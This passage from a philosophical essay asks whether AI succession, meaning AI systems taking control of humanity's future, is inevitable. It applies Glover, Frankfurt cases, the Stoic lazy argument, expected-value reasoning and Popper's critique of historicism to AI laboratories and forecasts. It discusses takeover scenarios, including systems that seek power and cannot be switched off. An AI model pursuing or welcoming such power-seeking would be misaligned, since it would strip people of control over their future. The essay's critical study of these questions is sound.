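An engineer might grant all this and still say that, as things stand, refusing to help would change nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another candidate would accept the job. Glover remarks that if this excuse is good, it covers almost any wrong, because someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

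Glover still takes the excuse seriously, because he thinks the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. He first separates acts that make a tiny difference from acts that make none. To illustrate tiny differences, he imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers again go hungry, but now each bandit can say that no villager would notice the one bean he took. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total, however small. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

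The principle doesn't cover the weapons scientist, whose refusal would leave the amount of research unchanged. Nor, Glover thinks, does it help to ask "what if everyone did that?" An accurate description of the act has to include the fact that another qualified person would take the job, and then the question gets the same answer as before. He puts more weight on side effects:

- A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the other candidates may have no interest in doing.
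- A refusal on principle makes such research a little less respectable among colleagues, and the person who refused can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
- A scientist who accepts but plans to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of life.
- Some effects feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals, and a refusal might help to start one.

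These considerations apply directly to AI researchers. The claim that someone else will do the work if they don't is also often only roughly true. Another researcher may start later or be less able, and a delay of a few months is a difference, even if succession comes in the end.

But Glover admits that side effects won't always justify refusing the job. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has little hope of finding other work, it may be better on balance to take it. Budolfson defends a related idea against Glover and others, that nobody has to make a serious sacrifice that would achieve nothing. An engineer who would lose a visa by resigning has some claim to this excuse, but one with three other job offers has much less because they would give up so little.

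Some people would refuse the work whatever the consequences. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: lies may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not through me. Glover objects that people who live by it may be keeping their own hands clean at other people's expense. He cites Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who could save nineteen of twenty captives from a firing squad by shooting the other one himself. The objection is strong there because nineteen more people die if the traveller refuses. It has little force against an AI engineer who refuses. If someone else really would do the same work just as well, refusing harms nobody, so even a strict consequentialist has no reason to object.

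### Blame without alternatives

The engineer's excuse assumes that people can't be responsible for an outcome that would have happened anyway. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged a similar assumption in 1969, and philosophers have argued over his examples ever since. In Swenson's version, in *Moral Luck and Avoidability*, a man called Black can use a chip to control how Jones votes. If Jones shows any sign of voting for someone other than candidate A, Black will make him vote for A. Jones knows nothing about this and votes for A of his own accord. He couldn't have avoided voting for A, but he seems fully responsible for doing so. Frankfurt explains, in a passage that Fischer quotes, that we could remove whatever made the act unavoidable from the story without changing what happened or why.

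Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, extend this from acts to their results. Sam plans to murder the mayor, and his friend Jack has secretly fitted him with a device that will force him to do it if he wavers. Sam never wavers, and Fischer and Ravizza hold him responsible both for shooting the mayor and for the fact that the mayor is shot, which he had no power to prevent. In their other example, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington, and all Joan can do is deflect it onto a less crowded part of the city. If she does, she may be responsible for where it lands, but not for the fact that it hits Washington. The cases differ in that the missile was already on its way to Washington, while Jack's device played no part in the shooting.

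Peter van Inwagen disagrees about Sam. *Reply to van Inwagen* states his principle that a person is responsible for a fact only if they could at some time have made it otherwise. On this view, Sam isn't responsible for the fact that the mayor is shot. The principle might also excuse a company for the fact that somebody built an AI successor, if the company couldn't have prevented that, but it wouldn't excuse the company for building one itself, which it could certainly have avoided.

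In a case about failing to act, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* starts from the common judgement that John isn't responsible for failing to save the child, though he is presumably to blame for not trying. If these judgements are right, inevitability is a better excuse for people who fail to stop a succession, who would be like John, than for those who carry it out, who could be like Sam.

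Unlike Jones and Sam, who don't know about the backup, AI companies know about their rivals. Levy, in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, argues that a person who knows someone else is ready to bring about the result anyway might be excused, even if they act freely. Frankfurt's explanation suggests that this depends on whether the company would have gone ahead if it had no rivals. If it would have, for money or glory, then its rivals aren't why it acted, and it is like Sam. If it is building AI only because others will, then it is claiming to be like Joan, and it needs to show that the outcome will be better than if it had left the work to them.

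### Ten laboratories

Suppose ten laboratories are each building an AI system that would bring about succession on its own. All ten go ahead, and succession happens. Each laboratory can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. If blame depends on the difference each one made, then nobody is to blame for succession, even though all ten laboratories brought it about on purpose.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes this as a case where the view that only consequences matter seems to fail by its own standard. The results are bad because enough people act in a certain way, but the view can't condemn any of the acts. Glover's divisibility principle doesn't solve the problem here, because he limits it to harms that come in degrees, and in this example succession is all or nothing, like winning an election.

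The zeros depend on each laboratory being certain that the others will go ahead. Suppose instead that each of the other nine will do so with probability p, independently of the rest. One laboratory's restraint prevents succession only if all nine others hold back too, so

chance that one laboratory's restraint is decisive = (1 − p)^9

If p is 0.9, the chance is one in a billion. If p is 0.5, it is one in 512, and if p is 0.1, it is about 39 per cent. If succession would kill eight billion people, even a chance of one in 512 is worth about 16 million lives on average. If four of the other nine publicly stop for good and the remaining five stay at 0.5, the chance rises to one in 32. Real laboratories watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. This could make restraint more effective if others follow, or less effective if they speed up to replace whoever stopped.

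If p really is 1 and one laboratory finishes first, that laboratory is in Sam's position. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, it is responsible for succession even though the other nine were close behind. The other nine didn't bring succession about, but they deserve little credit for that, because they were trying to and lost the race. They also gave the winner its excuse, because each laboratory can say that one of the others would have done it anyway.

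Even then, each laboratory could also promise to stop if the other nine make and keep the same promise, with some way of checking. If the others refuse, it has given up nothing, so it can't object that the promise would be a futile sacrifice. If all ten sign, succession doesn't happen. So if a laboratory says it is powerless to prevent succession but refuses to make this promise, its inaction is at least partly a choice.

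### What people could still owe each other

If succession is bad but everyone acting together really couldn't prevent it, then no one has a duty to prevent it, because "ought" implies "can." But people may still have other duties concerning succession that they can carry out. A doctor whose patient is certain to die still has to treat the pain and tell the truth, and may be able to give the patient another year.

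The most basic remaining duty is not to contribute, which almost anyone can fulfil by doing other work. Glover would question this duty in cases where refusing changes nothing. Delay is easier to defend, because ten more years in which eight billion people run their own affairs would be a benefit even if succession followed. People may also be able to make the outcome less bad, as Joan did, for example by working to ensure that humans survive succession and keep some protection under it. Those who helped to make succession unavoidable owe more than everyone else, just as the student who went to the cinema owes the professor an apology and a late paper.

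Finally, anyone who sees succession coming should warn other people. People who expect to lose control of their future might want to plan differently for their children, or decide what to ask of their successors while they can still bargain. They might also check the forecast and find a mistake in it.

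## Is effort pointless if the outcome is already settled?

Someone who thinks AI succession is inevitable may say that warning others, campaigning for delay or bargaining over terms is wasted effort, since the outcome is already settled. Greek philosophers called this reasoning the *argos logos*, the lazy or idle argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would do nothing.

### The patient and the doctor

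The classic version of this question is in Cicero's *De Fato*, a dialogue from 44 BC (translated by H. Rackham, 1942). In its example, you are ill and wondering whether to call a doctor.

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
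4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

This argument is a dilemma, which divides the future into two cases and reaches the same conclusion in each. Opponents of the Stoics used it against the Stoic view that an unbroken chain of causes fixes everything that happens. They thought that if Stoicism implied that the sick shouldn't call doctors, that was a reason to reject Stoicism. Someone who uses the argument to justify giving up on AI accepts both fate and the conclusion these opponents considered absurd.

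Not believing in fate isn't enough to escape the argument, because, as Cicero points out, it works just as well without the word. Either it has been true from all eternity that you will recover or it has been false, and the rest follows as before. The sceptic Carneades answered this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* illustrates his answer with a man who gets cancer, seeks treatment and dies of something else at the age of 100. If someone said in 2020 that he would not die of cancer, that was true because of what happened later, including his treatment. In the same way, if it is true today that AI systems will one day control the future, that may be because of things people have yet to do.

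Ferreira (2012) shows in *Is Diogenianus a Source for Chrysippus’ Reply to the Idle Argument?* that the argument's flaw is in the phrase "whether or not". The phrase implies that if you are going to recover, you would recover even without a doctor, and that if you are not, you would stay ill even with one. The argument needs both claims, but neither follows from the outcome being settled. If you are going to recover, it may be because you will call a doctor who has the right drug.

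In *Against Celsus*, the Christian theologian Origen dismisses the argument as a quibble and offers a parody that has exactly the same form but persuades nobody. In the parody, if it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman, and if it is decreed that you won't, you won't have them either way, so there is no point in sleeping with a woman.

### Chrysippus's reply

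Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, believed in fate but denied that every fated outcome will happen whether or not a person acts. He held that simple outcomes will come whatever a person does, while connected outcomes, which he called co-fated, come only together with certain actions. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. Likewise, if a patient is fated to recover by calling a doctor, the call is fated too.

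*The Stoics on Fate and Freedom* (O'Keefe, 2016) gives a modern case. A snake has bitten you, and past causes have already settled that you will go to hospital, get the antivenom and live. It can still be true that you would have died if you had stayed at home. Thinking before you make a decision can be useful for the same reason. If you are going to accept a job offer after weighing it up, it doesn't follow that you would have accepted it without thinking.

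The Laius and Milo examples are a little too easy, since having a son and wrestling by definition involve somebody else. Ferreira discusses a better one, preserved by the historian Eusebius. Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without being hit. Hegesarchus would be absurd to conclude that he can fight with his hands down, because the prediction was based on how well he guards himself.

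Scholars disagree about how much this reply achieves. One difficulty is telling the two kinds of outcome apart. Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this inapt because the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example would have been that he will die at some time. David Sedley defends Cicero's wording, on the reading that if Socrates had escaped from prison, he would have died on the same day anyway, because the guards would have caught him again or he would have fallen ill on the run. Susanne Bobzien, who wrote the standard modern study of Stoic determinism, objects that this revives the lazy patient's argument. If nobody can tell which outcomes are simple, the patient can always say that perhaps this death is one of them.

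Bobzien's objection seems right as a point about excuses. People shouldn't stop trying to block the routes to an outcome just because there *might* be many of them. But Sedley's picture of Socrates also fairly describes what a believer in inevitable succession has to defend, which is that if people blocked one route, succession would happen by another.

Tad Brennan's criticism in *The Stoic Life* (2005) is more radical. According to Bailly's lecture notes, *Brennan Chapter 16*, Brennan thinks the reply would help only if we knew that a particular action was necessary for the result we want, and we almost never know this. Plenty of patients recover without a doctor. He compares the lazy argument to Newcomb's problem, in which you may take a closed box alone, or the box and an extra $1,000. Scientists who are nearly always right have already put $1 million in the box if they predicted that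 you would take it alone, and nothing if they predicted that you would take both. Since the contents can't change now, you seem to be $1,000 better off taking both, whatever the scientists did. Brennan replaces the scientists with fate and the $1,000 with laziness, so you come out ahead by saving yourself the effort, whatever fate has arranged.

The comparison fails because a doctor's treatment affects whether you recover, while your choice has no effect on what is in the box. "Either way, I'm better off not trying" is sound reasoning only when trying makes no difference to the outcome. Otherwise a driver could argue that she should leave her seat belt off, because she will either die in a crash this year or she won't, and the belt is slightly uncomfortable in both cases. An action can also be worth taking without being necessary, just as a seat belt is worth wearing even though you would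 survive most journeys without one.

*Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (Hildebrandt 2022) reports Brennan's reply that if the outcome is already set, nobody can change how likely it is. That is true in the sense that only one future will happen. But the patient doesn't know which one. The patient does know that people with this illness recover more often if they get treatment, because the treatment works, and that is enough to decide whether to get it.

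Brennan also imagines people trapped in a rocket heading for the sun. It is no comfort to them that they are co-fated to cross the orbit of Venus on the way. But their situation is hopeless because nobody on board can steer, and determinism doesn't imply that people can't steer. A rocket with working controls would be just as determined. Bailly makes a related objection, that in real life we don't know we are in such a rocket.

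Soto (2024) makes a milder complaint in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, arguing that Chrysippus never explains what would motivate someone to act in a world where everything is fated. That is true, but a patient who wants to live already has a motive, and Chrysippus only has to show that the lazy argument gives no reason to abandon it.

### The argument with AI in it

Here is the lazy argument again, with succession in place of recovery:

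1. If AI succession is going to happen, it will happen whether or not people try to prevent it.
2. If AI succession is not going to happen, it will not happen whether or not people try to prevent it.
3. Either it is going to happen or it is not.
4. So there is no point in trying to prevent it.

The mistake is again to infer "will happen whether or not people try" from "will happen". Even if the outcome is already settled, whether succession comes may depend on whether enough people try to stop it.

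Succession would require researchers to design the systems, investors to pay for the chips and power stations, and legislators to allow it all or fail to stop it. Companies and armies would then have to hand over more and more of their decisions. Until AI systems can do all of these things for themselves, succession is co-fated with what people do, as Oedipus's birth was co-fated with Laius sleeping with Jocasta. So succession could be determined and still be something people are able to avoid.

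Origen's parody also applies to AI succession. If succession is going to happen, it will happen whether or not anybody builds an AI, and if it isn't, it won't happen even if they do, so investing in AI is pointless. Anyone who rejects this argument must also reject the argument that resistance is pointless, because both use the same reasoning.

Forecasts of succession are often like the forecast about Hegesarchus. An analyst might put the probability of succession at 95 per cent because she expects governments to do very little about it. As with the village shop, her forecast is no evidence that doing more would fail. It may even become self-fulfilling if governments read it and relax. To find out whether effort is futile, we would also need her estimate of the probability of succession if governments tried hard. If that were also 95 per cent, she would have an argument for futility, but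 if it were 60 per cent, her forecast would be a reason for governments to try.

For the lazy argument to hold, succession has to happen whatever people do, individually or together. This could be true in two main ways. Control might already have passed to AI systems that nobody can switch off, as in Brennan's rocket example. Or there might be so many routes to succession that closing some always leaves others open, as in Sedley's reading of the death of Socrates. In that case, a ban in one country would move the work to another, and a treaty between all the countries that make advanced chips would collapse or, if it survived, a secret project using older hardware would go undetected. Each of these is a claim about politics or engineering that somebody could check, and a general belief that the future is fixed doesn't support any of them.

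Even that would establish only that people can't prevent succession. Its date and terms would need separate arguments. A well-known Stoic image shows a dog tied to a cart, which can trot along behind or be dragged. The image suggests that the destination is the same whatever the dog does, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether Chrysippus meant this, because it would have made deliberation futile, which he denied. But even if the destination is fixed, the dog's efforts affect how it arrives.

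### Which mistake is safer?

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around AD 200, attacked the Stoics with several versions of the lazy argument. Hildebrandt thinks most of them fail for the reasons Chrysippus gave, but that one does not. In that version, Alexander supposes that we can't tell whether determinism is true, and asks whether it would be more dangerous to accept it wrongly or to reject it wrongly.

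Alexander argues that it is safer not to believe in fate. If everything is fated and we wrongly believe that some things are up to us, he thinks little harm is done, because we will do what we were always going to do. The danger, he says, "extends only to words". But if some things are up to us and we wrongly believe that everything is fated, we may stop deliberating and fail to do much that we should.

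Alexander assumes that believers in fate will turn lazy because they think the outcome will be the same whatever they do. Hildebrandt accepts that Chrysippus could talk most people out of this reasoning, but she adds two other reasons an ordinary person might give up. They might doubt that their actions are really their own if their character comes from outside causes, or they might share Brennan's worry that we can't know which actions matter. Neither reason has to be correct for her argument to work, as long as it could persuade ordinary people. She points out that people who give up could do harm even if determinism were true. A determinist could be right about the universe and still let a child drown by not trying to help. Psychologists would have to find out how many people would react this way, and the Stoics could reply that most of us have a natural drive to help that no theory is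 likely to remove.

Alexander claims that someone who believes in freedom risks only a mistake in words. This is odd, because it assumes that if everything is fated, our beliefs make no difference to what we do, which is close to the mistake in the lazy argument. False beliefs can do damage even in a determined world.

His question is more useful if we ask it about the belief that *nobody can prevent succession*, which, unlike determinism, would be a reason not to try. But wrongly believing that succession can be prevented can also do harm, because people may waste money and political goodwill on trying to stop it and neglect to prepare for it. Hildebrandt notes that scholars have compared Alexander's argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what there is to gain if he exists. She considers Alexander's argument only half a wager, because it weighs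 the risks of each belief but leaves out the benefits. A Stoic might say, for instance, that people who believe in fate are happier because they learn to want only what happens.

Wagers of this kind also give only practical reasons for a belief, not evidential ones. An evidential reason bears on whether the belief is true, and a practical reason bears on whether holding it would do any good. A job applicant may interview better if she is certain of getting the job, which gives her a practical reason to be certain but is no evidence that she will get it. Alexander's practical reasons likewise can't show that succession is avoidable, and most people can't make themselves believe something just because it would be useful.

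Someone who thinks succession is probably unavoidable can keep that belief and separately ask whether the remaining chance is worth acting on. People insure their houses even though they believe there will be no fire.

### What a small chance is worth

Someone might be 90 per cent confident that a bad form of succession will happen whatever people do, and 10 per cent confident that a serious effort would lower its probability by 20 percentage points, say from 60 to 40 per cent.

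| | Effort changes nothing (90%) | Effort helps (10%) | Overall chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| Serious effort | 100% | 40% | 94% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by her confidence in each column. Without effort, the figure is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 per cent, and with effort it is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 per cent. So effort lowers the overall figure by 2 percentage points. The starting figure of 60 per cent doesn't affect this result, since a fall from 30 to 10 would also give 0.1 × 20 = 2. The gain is zero only if she is completely certain that effort is futile, and nobody has good enough evidence to justify that certainty.

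Two points is not much, and whether it justifies the cost depends on how bad the outcome would be:

effort is worth its cost if 0.02 × harm of the bad outcome > cost of the effort

The cost therefore has to be less than a fiftieth of the harm. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. If a bad succession did only as much harm as losing one year of that output, it would be worth spending up to about $2 trillion to gain the 2 points. If it killed eight billion people, the 2 points would save 160 million lives on average. But if she expects succession to be only slightly worse than continued human control, an expensive effort would not be worth it, and if she expects it to be better, she should not try to prevent it.

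These figures are for the whole effort, not for any one person. If it took a million people, the average share in the extinction case would be 160 lives, which compares well with the number most careers save. If it took a billion, the share would be about a sixth of a life. Averages can mislead, because a campaign may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size.

The case for effort has to account for more than the money spent. Slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it could do, such as new medicines. Effort might also backfire: a 5 per cent chance that it *raises* the probability of the bad outcome by 20 points would halve the gain, and a 10 per cent chance would eliminate it.

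This kind of calculation is unreliable when the chance of success is tiny. It would seem to justify almost any sacrifice for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a large enough harm, but nobody can estimate a probability that small, and an equally small chance of making things worse would cancel it. A 10 per cent chance doesn't have these problems, and people regularly have surgery, start companies and fight court cases at such odds when the stakes are high enough.

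Prevention also has to be compared with other uses of the same effort. In the table, succession happens at least 94 times out of 100, so preparing for it has a good chance of being useful. If the same money could make a bad succession 5 per cent less bad, for example by securing some legal protection for humans under it, that would be worth 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, more than twice as much as prevention. Someone who accepts these numbers should probably fund preparation first and then ask whether prevention is still worth its price.

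## Can anyone know where history is going?

Anyone who puts the chance of AI succession at 96 per cent is making a forecast about the large-scale course of history. Karl Popper thought nobody could make such forecasts scientifically. He used the word *historicism* for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. His main target was Marx, who thought he had found the laws by which capitalism would give way to socialism. If Marx was right, politics can at most lessen the "birth pangs" of what is coming, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Popper. Successionists who ask only for a gentle handover give politics much the same role.

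In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper argued that the course of history cannot be predicted. His most famous argument in the book is about the growth of knowledge, but his distinction between laws and trends is a stronger objection to claims that AI succession is inevitable.

### Eclipses and revolutions

Astronomers can say, without any "if", that there will be a total eclipse of the sun on 2 August 2027. Popper called forecasts of this form, "Y will happen", unconditional prophecies. Most scientific predictions are conditional and have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry shows how scientists get from one to the other:

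conditional predictions + statements that the conditions hold = unconditional prophecy

Astronomers can predict eclipses because they know how bodies with given masses and positions will move, and they know the actual masses and positions. This works over long periods only because the solar system is, in Popper's words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Hardly anything outside disturbs it, and the same motions keep repeating. Human society is nothing like this, so Popper concluded that our ability to predict eclipses gives us no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

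The philosopher Richard Hudelson objected that Popper never showed that laws of social development don't exist, or that we can't know them. That seems right. But even someone who knew such laws would need to know that the conditions they depend on would hold for decades, and forecasts about society usually go wrong by assuming that such conditions will last.

### The argument from new knowledge

Popper came to think he could do better than call historicism a poor method. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the argument from his 1957 preface, which runs as follows:

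1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

Popper defended the second step informally by arguing that we can't know today what we will learn only tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had described in working detail how the internet would operate, that design would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He also claimed to have a proof, published in 1982, that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results.

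But people can sometimes predict that a discovery will be made without knowing what it will be. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to read the human genome in about fifteen years, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. In 1990 they didn't know the sequence, but they knew roughly how to find it and how big the job was. The prediction that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works is of the same kind. It is less certain, because nobody knows what steps remain, but Popper's argument doesn't rule it out.

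Popper's argument also doesn't rule out giving odds. An insurer can't say which drugs chemists will have invented by 2050, but it can still estimate how long its customers will live. The estimate may be poor, but making one isn't logically impossible. Popper himself said that his argument was compatible with predicting what will happen under certain conditions, as economists do, and that it applied only to developments that new knowledge might influence. It can therefore allow predictions about how companies respond to incentives, or how selection works among competing systems, so Marcuse had reason to call Popper's announcement of historicism's collapse "somehow premature".

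The argument is more useful against claims about what will happen after the discovery, because that depends on what researchers learn. They might learn how to build superintelligent systems that reliably accept correction, or that nobody can. Someone who predicts only that researchers will understand intelligence can't yet say which, and so can't say who will be in charge afterwards.

### Laws and trends

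Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of a law, that every thread of a given structure breaks under any weight of more than one pound. From this law, you can predict that such a thread will break if you hang two pounds on it. A trend only describes what has been happening in a particular place and period, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx had noticed that the means of production were accumulating, but Popper says we should hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

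Karl Popper thought historicists treat their favourite trend as if it depended on no conditions. In his view, they accuse others of being unable to imagine change but can't themselves imagine "a change in the conditions of change".

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry goes further and says that no prediction can be based on a trend. That is too strong, since a school can sensibly plan for more pupils when it knows families are still moving into the area. The school needs evidence about why numbers are rising and whether the causes will last. The same applies to the trend towards more capable AI, which depends on investment, chips, electricity and government permission.

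Popper also argued that some processes happen only once. Watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, would not tell you that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists know it will because they have seen many other caterpillars do so. As far as we know, life on earth has evolved only once, so nobody can test a supposed law of its whole development on a second case. A unique history can still contain many smaller events of the same type, such as extinctions or arms races, and forecasters can learn from those.

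### Two camps in the AI debate

People who argue about AI disagree about history in just these ways. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine whether advanced AI will transform society, which is a broader question than succession. They work at Georgetown University's government department, and their method is to read influential texts, trace where the ideas came from and draw out the assumptions. They divide the writers into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each with a strong and a weak version:

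| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will probably transform society | AI will inevitably transform society |
| Skeptics | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the usual ones are wrong | Nobody can make useful long-range forecasts |

The camps are deliberately simplified, and the study doesn't measure how many people belong to each.

The oldest forecast in their history illustrates Popper's complaint. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal mining. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had observed that coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, but this was a trend that depended on conditions, and those conditions changed. If the doubling had continued, output in 2025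 would have been more than 5,000 times its 1900 level. It was only about twelve times as high.

The best-known modern version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. But he thinks each new technology builds on earlier ones, so that the curves together produce endless exponential growth. He traces this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the Big Bang. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, an event he calls the Singularity and describes as our "destiny".

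Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that the growth Kurzweil sees is the middle of a larger S-curve. It is hard to settle this by looking at past growth. The standard S-curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the time when growth is halfway to the ceiling. Long before m, this is almost the same as the exponential curve y = L × e^(k(t − m)). When y has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, the two differ by only about 1 per cent. So a long record of exponential growth is what both men would expect to see early on, and to find the ceiling we would need to know what limits the process.

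Modis has also relied too heavily on a curve. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92 per cent, though they note that Modis didn't intend his number as a strict scientific prediction. Another critic, Graeme Donald Snooks, accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism but then offers a different model of human and cosmic development.

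Fisher and Severini conclude that the two camps disagree over three questions that science can't settle:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it?
- Over what stretch of time can anyone sensibly make predictions about technology?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back, keep level with them or fall behind?

On the last question, they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. If so, the world has to double its research effort that often just to keep the same pace. This is a serious problem if all the researchers are human, but less so if AI systems can do the research.

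In their view, strong transformationalists have to be certain that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that progress will remain exponential. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each claim, and treats the three as independent, should be only 73 per cent confident of them all (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). This is a good objection to the word "inevitable".

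But they make the questions sound more philosophical than they are. People can test whether machines can do a given intellectual task. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of their skeptics, argued that systems which learn from human behaviour won't perform better than humans, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Someone like Sutton, who gives no date, also doesn't need growth to be exponential. If progress were slower, researchers would reach superintelligence later, unless progress stopped altogether.

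### Prophecies and predictions about AI

We can use Popper's distinction to sort claims about the future of AI. Sutton's remark that AI is the universe's "inevitable next big step" and Kurzweil's talk of destiny are both unconditional prophecies, because neither comes with conditions under which it would fail. So is the claim that AI is the next stage of evolution, unless the speaker says what would have to be true for AI to outcompete people. That claim also assumes that the earlier stages form a series with a rule for continuing it, and we have only one universe from which to work out the rule.

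The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim, that a "posthuman" future is likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. In 1983 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared the Singularity inevitable. He later added a claim about competition that we can also state as a conditional: if superintelligence would bring a huge advantage and nothing restrains the rivals, they will race to build it. Popper would allow both conditional claims, because we can ask whether their conditions hold and what might change them.

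A gloomy forecast can be conditional too. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* compares manifesto-like texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could kill everyone; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. The paper argues that all three movements present AI's path as predetermined. That seems unfair to MIRI. It predicts disaster if developers build misaligned superintelligence, and it calls for governments to halt or strictly control the work, which makes sense only if people might heed the warning.

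Sutton's four-step argument is better than his remark about the universe, because it gives reasons. Popper's criticisms affect the steps to different degrees.

Humanity's lack of a single authority can support a prophecy only if it lasts until succession happens. Sutton gives no date for succession, and unlimited time makes it more likely both that researchers will work out intelligence and that governments will find a way to act together. If governments had only a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance over a century would be about 63 per cent. The outcome depends on which happens first, and Sutton's argument doesn't establish that.

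The claim that researchers will eventually understand intelligence still holds, for the reason given in the genome example. It is reasonable to predict that they will then build superintelligence if today's incentives last.

Sutton treats it as a law that the most intelligent agents inevitably gain resources and control. A law has to hold in new cases, and this one has obvious exceptions among humans. In 1945 some of the cleverest physicists alive worked under an army general, and politicians decided what to do with their bomb. Sutton could reply that differences among humans are too small to matter, and that humans dominate other animals because the gap is so much larger. But that leaves him with one example, which is too few to establish a law. The example also differs from the case of AI, because other animals didn't design humans.

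So Popper gives us no reason to think Sutton's prediction is wrong. But his criticisms do require the argument to be conditional: AI succession will follow if humanity stays divided, research continues, and the resulting systems both seek power and can keep it. Someone could think each condition is probable, but that would not make succession inevitable.

### History as an alibi

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, raised a different objection in "Historical Inevitability", a lecture published in 1954. Wolfson College, Oxford, records that he delivered it under the title "History as an Alibi". He argued that if impersonal forces settle everything people do, their freedom to choose is an illusion. Simon's *Berlin contra Carr* quotes a passage saying that ideas such as responsibility, blame and justice would then have no content. Berlin thought that people who believed in determinism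 could not consistently go on praising and blaming each other as they do, though he didn't claim to have disproved determinism itself.

Berlin's complaint goes too far if determinism means only that every choice has causes, because that doesn't excuse the driver who ran the red light. The complaint is stronger against people who leave human choices out of their explanations. Fisher and Severini make a similar criticism of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose book *The Coming Wave* in their view treats technology as if it had a fate of its own. Saying "AI will take over lending" makes the change sound like something nobody chooses, while "Bank managers will hand lending decisions to AI systems" describes the same event and names the people who can be asked to explain it.

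E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, replied to both Popper and Berlin in lectures he published in 1961. According to *History and causality* (2014), he took determinism to mean only that there are no "causeless events". He also gave up part of the position Popper was attacking when he remarked that historians "no longer speak of historical 'laws'" (quoted in the University of Turku's *History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr*).

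Carr's main reply, in *What is History*, concerns accidents. He accuses Popper and Berlin of assuming that historians who look for significance in events must be trying to fit all of experience into a tidy order, which any accident would ruin. He says historians actually build working models from a small selection of facts, as scientists do. He also suspects that people on the losing side of history like to attribute it to chance, just as students with poor degrees like to think exams are a lottery. One could be similarly suspicious of successful AI founders who consider their success inevitable, though Carr admits that explaining where a belief came from doesn't refute it.

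Carr, however, was skeptical of inevitability. Marx suggested that accidents can speed history up or slow it down, and that they cancel out in the end. Carr called this juggling with words, and saw no reason to think that another accident would make up for Lenin's early death. People who say that a war, a ban or a change of leadership could only delay AI succession are making Marx's claim about technology. The claim may be more plausible in that case, because one laboratory can often repeat another's work, but it needs its own evidence.

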